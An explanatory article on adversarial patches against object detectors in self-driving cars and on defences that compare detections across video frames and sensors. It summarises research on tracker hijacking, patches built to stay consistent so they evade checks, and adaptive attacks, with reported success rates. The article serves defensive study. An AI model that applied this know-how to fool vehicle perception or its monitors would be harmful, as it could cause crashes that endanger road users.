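# Checking detections across video frames and sensors to catch adversarial patches

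## Adversarial patches, object detectors and the idea of a consistency check

An adversarial patch is a pattern, confined to a small area of a scene or image, that an attacker has optimised to make a machine-learning model err. Some patches target object detectors, the programs that find and label cars, people and road signs in camera images. The first patches attacked simpler programs that give one label to a whole picture. According to *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a paper on defending detectors, Brown and colleagues first showed that an attacker who alters pixels in only one region can carry out the attack in the physical world. Other researchers then used patches against traffic-sign and person detectors.

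A consistency check is a defence that compares two observations of the same scene rather than searching the pixels for a patch. The observations might be of one car in successive frames, or they might come from a camera and a radar. The check raises an alarm when they differ too much.

The running example comes from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023). An attacker mounts a screen on the back of a car and displays a patch on it, which causes the self-driving car behind to label the car ahead as a person. On a motorway, this could make the self-driving car stop suddenly.

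### What a detector and a tracker put out

An object detector takes one image and returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label such as "car", and a confidence score.

The detector produces that list by pruning a longer one. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) attacks YOLOv2, an early detector that divides the image into a grid and proposes five candidate boxes per cell. Each candidate has an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability for every label. YOLOv2 drops the candidates whose objectness falls below a fixed threshold, then removes near-duplicates. A patch can therefore hide a car without making it look like empty road, by pushing the scores of the car's candidate boxes below the threshold. The planning software then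 receives the same list as if the road were empty.

Comparing boxes requires a measure of overlap. The standard one is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(A, B) = area shared by A and B / total area covered by A and B

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two boxes with areas 6 and 9 share an area of 1. Together they cover 6 + 9 − 1 = 14, so the IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. Identical boxes score 1. In their tests, Cohen and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.5 between a predicted box and the true one. IoU is 0 for any two boxes that do not overlap, whether they are a few pixels apart or at opposite edges of the image, which makes it awkward to build a check on. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes variants that add a penalty for the distance between the boxes' centres.

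A basic detector treats every frame separately, and a tracker links its detections across frames. In the common design that Yang and colleagues survey, the tracker predicts where each known object's box should be in the new frame, typically by assuming constant velocity. It then uses IoU to match these predictions with the new detections. The resulting sequence of boxes is the object's track. Trackers also have rules for how many frames they need to confirm or delete a track, so an error in one frame may or may not reach the rest of the system.

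An object's track records its position, size and apparent speed over time. Man and colleagues point out that systems traditionally predict an object's label and its track independently. The two can therefore be compared.

### Patches and the three attack goals

Much of the early research on fooling vision models used faint changes spread over a whole image, which an attacker could make only with access to the image file. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines a physical attack as one that assumes no such access. The attacker changes the object or the light falling on it, but doesn't alter the picture the camera takes. Patches suit physical attacks well because they can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes and need only a limited surface.

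An attacker can present an adversarial pattern by any method that puts the right colours in front of the lens. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a defence against patterns printed on paper, shown on screens and cast by light projectors. A projector lets the attacker work from a distance without touching the object, but the projected light mixes with the colour of the surface. The pattern's appearance also depends on the camera's position, a difficulty that *VIPA* (2026) includes in its description of projector attacks.

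A pattern shown on a screen can change while the camera is recording, which matters for checks over time. Hoory and colleagues fixed flat screens to a real car and switched patterns by hand as the camera moved around it. YOLOv2 missed the car or labelled it as something else in up to 90% of the video frames. They had full knowledge of the detector, which is now old, so the figure is better evidence that the attack is possible than of how often it would succeed today.

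Researchers commonly sort attacks on detectors by goal:

- Hiding attacks make the detector miss a real object. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a patch that cut the share of people found to 26.4%, on images in which the detector had found everyone before. It also describes a patch that may hide objects it does not even overlap.
- Misclassification attacks leave the object detected but give it the wrong label, as with the car labelled as a person.
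- Creation attacks make the detector report an object that is not there, such as a false stop sign.

The attacker's goal determines what a defender can still compare. Misclassification leaves a box in roughly the right place, with a size and history to check. A creation attack adds a box where there is no solid object, which another sensor may be able to show. A successful hiding attack leaves no box, so any check that starts from the detector's list has no detection of the hidden object to examine.

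### What the sensors measure

A camera records visible light as a grid of colours. It captures fine detail and texture, which help distinguish one kind of object from another, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Cameras also perform poorly in low light.

LiDAR measures distance and shape precisely by emitting infrared laser pulses and building a three-dimensional point cloud from the returns. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) notes that LiDAR bypasses surface texture, so an attacker who relies on the object alone can manipulate only its geometry.

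Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and speed towards or away from the sensor. It keeps working in fog and rain. Its spatial resolution is lower than that of cameras and LiDAR, according to *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026).

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects themselves emit, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. The image depends on surface temperature and emissivity (how readily a material radiates heat), and not directly on colour.

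A pattern of coloured ink can therefore mislead a camera-based detector while barely changing the LiDAR points, the radar echo or the heat image. This is the physical basis for comparing sensors, but it does not guarantee that the comparison will catch every patch, because a patch made of the right material can also mislead a thermal detector. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, built a patch from 24 panels whose emissivity changes under electrical control. In outdoor tests, it misled thermal detectors in up to 91.55% of cases.

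### Two accounts, a score, a threshold and an alarm

A consistency score s(A, B) measures how much the two accounts, A and B, disagree. The check raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. If the score measures agreement instead, as IoU does, the check raises an alarm when the score falls below τ.

A defence in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) has all of these parts. It is designed for a group of vehicles that share sensor data, one of which may be sending false data. For each object that matters to safety, the defence compares the detection from the pooled data with the detection from the car's own sensors. Where the two disagree, it computes an anomaly score for that part of the scene and flags the object if the score is above the 95th percentile of scores from clean cases. About one clean case in twenty also scores above this threshold, so some false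 alarms are expected.

The score can also be much cruder. PercepGuard, built by Man and colleagues, predicts an object's class from its track alone and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one result. Unlike a consistency check, a fusion system may merge two conflicting inputs without reporting the conflict.

An alarm means only that the sources being compared disagree. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that corruption of either the camera or the radar can produce the same inconsistency, so the disagreement does not always identify the faulty sensor. An alarm can also occur without an attack. In low light, a camera can miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects clearly, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) warns that a naive check would discard the correct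 LiDAR detection as a phantom. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists other non-adversarial causes, including fog, failing sensors and kinds of object absent from the training data.

Agreement between two detections is informative only if one could be wrong without the other. The same patch on the same car can fool both detections or only one, depending on when its effect starts and which sensors it reaches.

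### Four errors on the back of one car

Suppose first that the patch works only in some frames, so the detector labels the car ahead "car", "person", "car", "car", "person" in successive frames. Comparing neighbouring frames can reveal this flickering error. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Kang and colleagues based on the related rule that an object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Detectors also flicker without any attack, so the check needs some tolerance.

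Suppose the following car has labelled the vehicle ahead correctly for several seconds when the screen comes on, or when the gap closes enough for the patch to work. The label changes from car to person and stays there. A check that compares each frame only with the previous one finds only one disagreement, at the moment the label changes. A check that keeps a longer history can continue to flag that the object now labelled a person was previously labelled a car.

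If the car pulls out of a side road with its screen already on, the detector mislabels it from the first frame, and comparing labels across frames does not reveal the error. The label can still conflict with the box's shape or movement, since a person's box is usually tall and narrow and people on foot do not keep pace with motorway traffic. LiDAR or radar could also reveal the error by detecting something with the size or speed of a car. If the patch instead hid the car from the start, there would be no track to examine, and comparison with another sensor would be the main check left.

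The hardest case is an error that both sensors share. If the patch uses a material that affects both the visible and thermal images, and both detectors miss the car, the two sensors agree. *MEC-Patch* (2026) reports such a patch. In all its test scenarios, targets that the detectors had found with high confidence either disappeared or lost more than 0.4 in confidence, with consistent effects in visible light and infrared. A third sensor that the patch does not affect could still reveal the car, as could an earlier track if there was one. If the shared error were a wrong label, the movement comparison would also apply. It is less clear how easily attackers can produce shared errors on the road. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most dealt with a single sensor.

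Persistence is not enough to establish whether a detection is correct in any of these cases. A label that stays the same for ten seconds may be correct, or it may be caused by a patch that was present from the start. It may also be an error with no attacker involved. For example, a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van could produce a steady "person" label. A detection that lasts only three frames may be a real pedestrian passing between parked cars.

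Attackers can also aim for consistency. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack on camera systems that follow a moving target, including a version designed to keep its effects consistent over space and time. PercepGuard flagged this version 2.8% of the time on average, below the 5% false alarm rate its developers had reported on unattacked input.

### How to measure a check

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of unattacked cases that do. Both depend on what counts as a case. If a patch is active for 100 frames and the check raises an alarm in three of them, the detection rate is 3% per frame and 100% per track. A per-frame rate can also make false alarms seem rarer than they are. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% per frame produces about 18 false alarms a minute. Moving the threshold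 to catch more attacks normally raises the false alarm rate too, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Detection delay is the time from when the attack takes effect until the alarm, including the time needed to collect frames and run the check. The version of PercepGuard in the *FlyTrap* tests takes the last ten frames as input. At 30 frames a second, these span a third of a second, in which a car at 108 km/h travels ten metres.

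A check's coverage is the range of attack goals, objects, distances and conditions in which it has something to compare. Ferreira and colleagues observe that checks against other sensors work mainly for tasks with a geometrical component. For example, LiDAR can confirm that a pole has a flat board on it, but its point cloud gives little help in telling whether the board is a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Even a check with a high detection rate within its coverage leaves everything outside that coverage unchecked.

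In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to fool the detector and the check at once. PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks whose patches were designed only to change the label. For its basic form, which uses only boxes, the rate fell to 85.6% when Man and colleagues let the attacker optimise against the check as well. To pass a car off as a person, the attacker then had to change the shape of its boxes as well as its label, which is harder but evidently possible.

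## How long a patch's effect lasts and what a tracker does with it

A cross-frame check relies on detections that differ between frames, so it is less useful against a patch that works steadily. The evidence on how steadily physical patches work has changed since 2017.

### Patterns seen from a moving camera

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that an altered stop sign would fool a passing car only from a narrow range of distances. A camera has a fixed resolution, so the pixels it records change as the car approaches, and fine detail is lost at long range. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attack methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With the strongest method at 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered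 ones. At 1.5 metres the attack had almost no effect, with YOLO finding 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. In one run the detector reported an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others. They attributed even these two misreadings mostly to ordinary detector error. They concluded that a simple rolling majority vote over the frames should be enough for the car to recognise the sign.

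But the researchers made each pattern by optimising a single digital image, with no allowance for other viewpoints. They also acknowledged that their attack on the detector was inefficient. The tests are good evidence that a pattern made for one view fails in others. The researchers left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works in most views.

In an answer published the same year, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised patterns for their average effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a patterned turtle and took 100 photographs of it from varied viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, gave some other wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. This did not settle the matter for detectors, which also have to find the object. By December, three of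 the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that patterns could fool two standard detectors across whole image sequences, though only with large changes to the image. Some physical objects also fooled the detectors.

A patch that works from many viewpoints can still fail in some frames. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published hiding attacks on stop signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) and measured them outdoors. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign from the detector it was designed to fool.

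| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

RP2 hides the sign in 57% of frames on average, but those frames are clustered by distance, which matters for a cross-frame check. It hides the sign almost continuously beyond 20 metres and mostly stops working at closer range. Some of that long-range success probably has little to do with the patch, however. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested YOLOv2, the detector that RP2 targets, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* It detected an unaltered stop sign in 31% of frames at 15–20 metres and in none beyond 20.

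A patch's effect also depends on whether the target is moving. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a printed clothing pattern designed to hide pedestrians from raised cameras for many frames in a row. In physical tests, the detector still found a person standing still in 8.7% of frames and a person walking in 35.6%. Swinging limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body that it does not cover.

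### How a tracker confirms and deletes an object

The flicker reaches a tracker before it reaches the planning software. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe what the common design does in each frame once it has compared its predicted boxes with the new detections:

1. Where a prediction and a detection match, the tracker updates its Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. The estimate moves towards the detection, by an amount that depends on a setting for how noisy the detector's boxes are.
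2. A detection that matches nothing becomes a candidate. The tracker confirms it as an object only after H consecutive hits.
3. A track that matches nothing continues along its predicted path. The tracker deletes it only after R consecutive misses.

Jia and colleagues cite recommended values of 0.2 seconds for H and two seconds for R. At 30 frames a second, the tracker needs six hits to confirm an object and 60 misses to delete one. They note that deployed systems often use smaller numbers.

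If the tracker has followed the car ahead for several seconds and a patch then hides the car for ten frames, the planning software still receives a car at the predicted position. A false object that lasts five frames never gets past the candidate stage. Designers intended both outcomes because detectors often make brief errors. But the tracker's output doesn't show the ten-frame gap, so a check that looks for flicker has to read the raw detections, or at least the tracker's record of hits and misses.

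These rules test whether an object exists, not what class it belongs to. If the patch changes the car's label to "person" but leaves the box in place, the box still overlaps the track's predicted box. A tracker that matches on overlap alone therefore counts every such frame as a hit, and the track continues.

### The arithmetic of consecutive misses

Take a patch that hides an object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The probability that it hides the object in k particular frames in a row is p^k. For a tracker that deletes after 30 misses:

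- at p = 0.90, 0.90^30 ≈ 0.04, or 4%
- at p = 0.99, 0.99^30 ≈ 0.74, or 74%

A patch that hides an object in 90% of frames will usually fail to remove an established track within a given second of video, but small gains above 90% greatly improve its chances. If the tracker drops a track only after 60 consecutive misses, and misses are independent between frames, a 90% patch succeeds 0.2% of the time and a 99% patch succeeds 55% of the time.

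Jia and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate above 98%. The figure comes from 59/60, the success rate of a patch that fails in one frame out of 60. It is more a rough guide than a threshold. If the frames were independent, a patch with exactly that rate would hide an object in all of a given 60 frames about 36% of the time, and it would need a 98.9% success rate for an even chance of doing so.

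The 4% applies to a single stretch of 30 frames, and an attacker driving in front of the victim gets many such stretches. On average, a patch with p = 0.90 needs about 226 frames to produce its first run of 30 misses, which is seven and a half seconds at 30 frames a second. Requiring 60 misses raises the average wait to around three minutes. The deletion rule therefore delays the attack, and the length of the delay depends heavily on R.

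The assumption that frames are independent is weak, because neighbouring frames show the patch at nearly the same distance and angle and in nearly the same light. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. When Lu and colleagues photographed signs repeatedly in one setting, ordinary detector errors varied between photographs, while adversarial effects were consistent. Suppose p is 0.99 in half of all encounters, where the light suits the patch, and 0.81 in the other half. The average is still 0.90, but the chance of 30 straight misses is now the average of 74% and 0.2%, or about 37%, nine times the figure for independent frames. In the extreme case, where the patch works either throughout an encounter or not at all, the chance is 90%.

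Hiding an object from the start is much easier than hiding one the tracker already lists, because the tracker needs a run of hits before it adds an object. A rule that protects a car already on the list can therefore also delay adding a new one. If a patch hides the object in only half the frames, getting six consecutive hits takes 126 frames on average, or just over four seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for an object detected in every frame. If the patch hides the object in 90% of frames, the average wait is more than ten hours.

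Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated driving in their 2023 study. They measured how often detectors missed attacked stop signs at each distance, then dropped detections at those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames overall, but none made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, with ten runs at each speed. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance. That distance is about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour, and at 15–20 metres the detector still found a sign carrying the SIB attack in 90% of frames.

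The simulator dropped frames independently within each five-metre band. This removes the clustering of dropped frames that helps an attacker, so the absence of violations may somewhat understate the risk. When the same researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the rest of the driving system, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%.

### A short attack with a longer effect

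The discussion so far assumes that the attacker hides the object until the tracker drops its track. Jia and colleagues instead used the tracker's own error correction in an attack they named tracker hijacking. The patch removes the car's true box and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it with the existing track, so the filter estimates that the car has begun to move sideways. When the attack stops and the true box returns, the track has drifted too far away to match it.

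After the attack ends, the hijacked track can continue for up to R frames, or two seconds at the recommended setting. The tracker also has to register the real car as a new object, so the car stays missing for H frames, or 0.2 seconds. A vehicle at 108 km/h covers six metres in that time. Jia and colleagues say an attacker could make a parked car appear to pull out, causing an emergency stop, or make the car ahead appear to leave the lane.

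The attack was tested digitally on 20 clips, ten for each scenario, chosen by hand from 100 random clips in a public driving dataset. The attacker had full access to the detector, YOLOv3. An attack succeeded if the true box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. Attacks needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, while an attack that only erased the box reached at most 25%. Attacking a single frame succeeded 50% of the time at one common setting of the filter's noise parameter and 30% at another. These figures don't account for the difficulty of making a printed patch produce a box in the right place on a real road.

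Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *ControlLoc* that the earlier attack had limited effect even on digital video in tests on four detectors and four trackers. Their own version succeeded about 98% of the time on two driving datasets, roughly four times as often as the earlier attack. With a printed patch on the back of a real car, it succeeded in 77.5% of tests across different backgrounds and light conditions. They too had full access to the detector, though not to the tracker.

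After a hijacking, a check that trusts the track's recent history compares new detections with a history the attacker has already altered. But the attack also has to create a jump that a defender can look for: the box shifts, the car changes direction, and soon afterwards a second object appears close to where the first one was.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

Production cars can keep a detection far longer than a tracker does. In a 2024 study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues drove four recent models from best-selling brands past patched stop signs and speed limit signs. They designed the patterns on two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' own software. With three attack methods and the sign types each car could read, this made 30 combinations. They tested each one three times at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park.

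The attack worked on all three runs in 2 of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacker could not inspect.

One explanation is that the cars remember signs, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, covered the sign for between 20 and 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign after the full minute. These cars stored the sign's type and position, and cleared the entry only when they passed it. This suits signs because they don't move, whereas a moving car's remembered position would be out of date within a second.

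Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach to the sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in those stretches. Then:

success in hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

success in creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, while a creation attack has to work in only one. With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creation 97%. For the three attacks in the table above, the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach falls to 6.6% for RP2, 45.1% for SIB and 5.2% for FTE. Memory therefore defends well against hiding attacks but makes creation attacks worse, because a single false sighting stays stored. If an attack causes a wrong label, the outcome would depend on whether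 a later reading replaces the stored one, which the study did not test.

The road tests support the memory explanation less well than the formula does. The one car that showed no memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that did have it. Four cars are too few to show much about memory in general, but other differences between the systems must have mattered too. In the two successful attacks, the test runs began beyond the car's normal detection distance, around 50 metres, and at 5 miles an hour that approach takes over 20 seconds. If the car memorised stop signs as readily as it had in the memory test, each pattern must have worked almost without a lapse the whole way in. That is strikingly persistent for a pattern designed on other software and used against a production car, and it would leave almost no change between frames for a frame-to-frame comparison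 to detect.

### Detectors that take several frames at once

A tracker links objects across frames after a detector finds them. Some detectors themselves take several frames as input and could, in principle, use the earlier ones to correct the latest. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects such detectors. Their detector took four frames, half a second apart, and reported the objects in the last one. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A digital patch covering about 1% of the image cut the score for cars from 73.2 to 6.2.

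The patch was present in all four frames, so the detector had no clean earlier frames to use. To test how many frames an attacker needs to alter, the researchers replaced the patch with faint noise over the whole image and used another dataset, on which the detector scored 74.8 without an attack. Noise in the oldest frame alone lowered the score only to 58.5, even when it was designed for that frame, while noise in all four lowered it to 2.1. The frames just before the current one mattered most, and attacking only the current frame was much less effective than also attacking the recent frames before it. Clean frames therefore help such a detector, but a patch fixed to a car normally appears in every frame. Training the detector on patched images helped more, raising the score under attack from 6.2 to 61.9, although patches made for one specific scene could still cause errors.

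Huang and colleagues tested AdvSerial on a newer detector, Sparse4D-v3, which locates objects in three dimensions and carries information forward from earlier frames. With no attack, it failed to detect 36.0% of the targets in a small driving dataset. The failure rate was 36.2% with either AdvReal or T-SEA, two recent attacks not designed to work in consecutive frames, and 65.8% with AdvSerial. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector filters out attacks whose effect varies from frame to frame, but not consistent ones.

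Their own results suggest that frame-to-frame consistency only partly explains why attacks succeed. AdvTshirt, an older attack not designed for continuity, reached 64.6%, and NatPatch reached 57.8%. Both should have done much worse if consistency were the deciding factor. The high failure rate without any attack also makes it hard to know how well the detector worked on this dataset.

The link between continuous hiding and damage is clearer in their tests with ordinary trackers, though it varies by tracker. In a simulated street scene, the longest run of frames in which AdvSerial hid a pedestrian from YOLOv2 was typically about 11 and at most about 29, while AdvReal caused brief gaps in detection. DeepSORT, a tracker that depends on the detector's boxes, lost the pedestrian for up to 74 frames under AdvSerial, compared with 39 under AdvReal and ten with no attack. QDTrack, which also compares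 objects' appearance from frame to frame, lost the pedestrian for at most 13 frames with or without AdvSerial. SiamRPN++, which follows an image of its target and uses no detector, was almost unaffected, losing the pedestrian for at most eight frames under attack and six without.

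## Comparing detections between neighbouring frames

The simplest way to catch flicker before a tracker smooths it away is to compare the model's label for each frame with its labels for the neighbouring frames and flag any frame that differs. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) used this idea to protect video classifiers. *PAT* (Thakur and Li, 2021) lists that defence with an AUC of 77% on clips of human actions. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

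Video from a moving car is harder to check because objects cross the image, grow, and pass behind one another. The detector's output therefore changes between frames even when its detections are correct in both. A usable check has to distinguish these ordinary changes from those a patch causes.

### Building the comparison

A cross-frame check involves five decisions:

1. Choose a reference, usually an earlier frame or the detector's stored output for it.
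2. Allow for motion. The check can shift each earlier box using the object's estimated velocity, or it can use optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two images.
3. Match the earlier boxes with the current ones, or skip the matching and compare the detector's raw output, meaning all its candidate boxes and scores before pruning.
4. Compute a consistency score and compare it with the threshold.
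5. Decide what to store. The current frame will be the reference for a later one, so the check needs a rule for frames that it has flagged.

Matching boxes shows which object disappeared. But a patch that lowers a car's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 may leave the box in place, and the matched boxes then show no change. The raw output includes such partial effects, but YOLO-type detectors tie each candidate box to a position in a grid, so a car that moves from one cell to the next changes the numbers for both cells even without a patch.

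### How far back to look

Suppose a car's bounding box is 100 pixels wide and moves sideways at 300 pixels a second in a video with 30 frames a second, so it shifts 10 pixels per frame. The IoU between a box of width w and the same box shifted sideways by s pixels is (w − s)/(w + s). After one frame the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. After five frames it is 0.33, and after ten frames it is zero. Without motion compensation, a check that compares frames a third of a second apart would treat the car as having vanished.

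Compensation removes the predictable part of the movement, but cars also brake, turn and go behind other objects, and the prediction gets worse as the gap between frames grows. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI-generated video, includes a test of this on 50 genuine clips. Dropping every other frame doubled the apparent motion between frames and significantly raised the study's measure of change, even though that measure compensates for motion.

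If the check compares each frame with the one just before it, a steady patch causes a disagreement only once, when it switches on. At 30 frames per second, a gap of half a second gives 15 comparisons between a clean frame and an attacked one, so the check has more chances to raise an alarm. A longer gap also gives a slowly growing effect more time to become visible.

### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

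*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow to compensate for motion. The method estimates the flow between an earlier frame and the current one, adds a little random noise to the flow, and moves the earlier frame's pixels accordingly. This produces a "pseudo frame" that predicts the current frame. The detector then runs on both the pseudo frame and the real one.

For object detection, AdvIT takes each box in the pseudo frame and finds its highest IoU with any box in the real frame, ignoring labels. The score is the average of these values. If three cars have best overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, the score is 0.85. If an attack hides the third car, its best overlap might drop to zero, which would lower the score to 0.57.

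This definition suits hiding attacks better than other kinds. A car that the detector relabels as a person keeps its box, so the score doesn't change. A false stop sign adds a box to the real frame, but the average covers only boxes in the pseudo frame, so the score doesn't change either. Comparing labels as well would address the first gap, and repeating the match in the opposite direction would address the second.

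Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT against faint noise spread over whole frames. They reported detecting more than 95% of attacked frames across several video tasks, in about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. For object detection, the AUC was between 97% and 100%, even when the attacker also altered the earlier frames. Predicting from five earlier frames instead of one raised the average error of the pseudo frames from 0.069 to 0.104 but slightly improved detection, presumably because the benefit of more comparisons outweighed the poorer predictions.

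Attacked earlier frames did little harm, probably because the attacker had computed the noise separately for each frame. Moving the pixels along an imperfect flow estimate easily disrupts such noise, so the detector recovers on the pseudo frame and its output there disagrees with its output on the real frame.

Attackers design patches to survive this kind of disturbance. A patch on the back of a car moves with the car, so optical flow carries it into the pseudo frame, and the detector makes the same mistake on both frames. Man and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AdvIT is limited to noise of bounded size and vulnerable to patches that keep the flow consistent.

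Xiao and colleagues had already found signs of the problem. When they allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, the AUC for object detection was 98.3% using one earlier frame. When they allowed changes of up to 32 levels, it fell to 83.5% with one earlier frame and about 95% with five. Patches have no such limit on pixel changes.

AdvIT's detection rate hardly changed in a test where the attacker knew about the check. But that attacker altered only the current frame, and could influence the pseudo frame only by distorting the optical flow. A patch is already in the earlier frame, so this result is weak evidence of how well AdvIT detects patches. AdvIT should still detect a patch when the patch comes into view or starts to take effect, and whenever its effect flickers.

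The flow estimate can itself be attacked. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) showed that a patch covering less than 1% of the image can corrupt flow estimates far beyond its own area, in many cases erasing objects' motion completely. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) traced the weakness partly to poor design choices and showed how to correct them. Removing the patch before estimating the flow looks less promising. *Detection Defenses* (2023) tested two such defences against attacks designed to defeat them, and describes them in its subtitle as "an empty promise". For a check like AdvIT, corrupted flow would distort the pseudo frame and probably cause false alarms more often than missed attacks.

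Thakur and Li's method, PAT, does not use optical flow. It averages the frames before and after the current one, subtracts the current frame, and gives the difference to a network trained to recognise noise. On attacks that altered only some frames of each clip, its AUC was 97.6%, compared with 97% for AdvIT. PAT has to wait for the next frame, and it shares AdvIT's weakness. A patch that stays still in the image cancels out in the subtraction, and a moving one leaves much the same trace as any other patterned object.

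### ADAV and the half-second comparison

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a cross-frame check designed specifically for patches. ADAV targets patches that suppress most or all detections in an image, including those of objects the patch doesn't touch. Its detector is YOLOv5s, which proposes 25,200 candidate boxes for each image.

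ADAV compares this raw output with the output from half a second earlier, without compensating for motion. The score is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two outputs. Pairs of clean frames had a mean score of 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When the later frame contained a patch, the mean was 46.9 and the standard deviation 4.7. Ordinary driving therefore produces, on average, more than half the score of an attacked pair.

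When the score exceeds the threshold, ADAV calculates how strongly each pixel affects the score and adds up the results in regions of 20 by 20 pixels. It treats regions with totals far above the image's median as part of a patch and paints them a neutral colour. The detector then runs again on the masked image. Mu chose the alarm threshold and the masking threshold together, giving equal weight to performance on clean and attacked video.

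The two means look well separated. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a threshold of about 37.7 would make the two error rates equal. It lies 1.96 standard deviations above the clean mean and 1.96 below the attacked mean, so it would wrongly flag about 2.5% of clean pairs and miss about 2.5% of attacked pairs.

The results on video were worse. Mu took 100 40-second dashcam clips and digitally inserted a patch into a copy of each, starting between one and ten seconds into the clip. The patch moved around the image, and its scale varied between 0.2 and 2. At a scale of 1, it covered 9.8% of the image.

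| Patch scale | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Below 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Recall is the detection rate per frame, and precision is the share of flagged frames that contained a patch. Mu considers small patches less important because their attacks are weaker. But "small" here includes anything below about 6% of the image, and the patch that crippled Pavlitskaya and colleagues' multi-frame detector covered only about 1%.

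The false alarm rate has to be inferred from these figures. If half of the frames contained a patch, a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.83 imply a rate of

0.95 × (1 − 0.83) / 0.83 ≈ 0.19

or 19% of clean frames. The assumption of equal halves fits the reported accuracy, since the average of 95% and 81% is 88%. The figures for small patches give about 21% on the same assumption. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 19% means nearly six false alarms every second.

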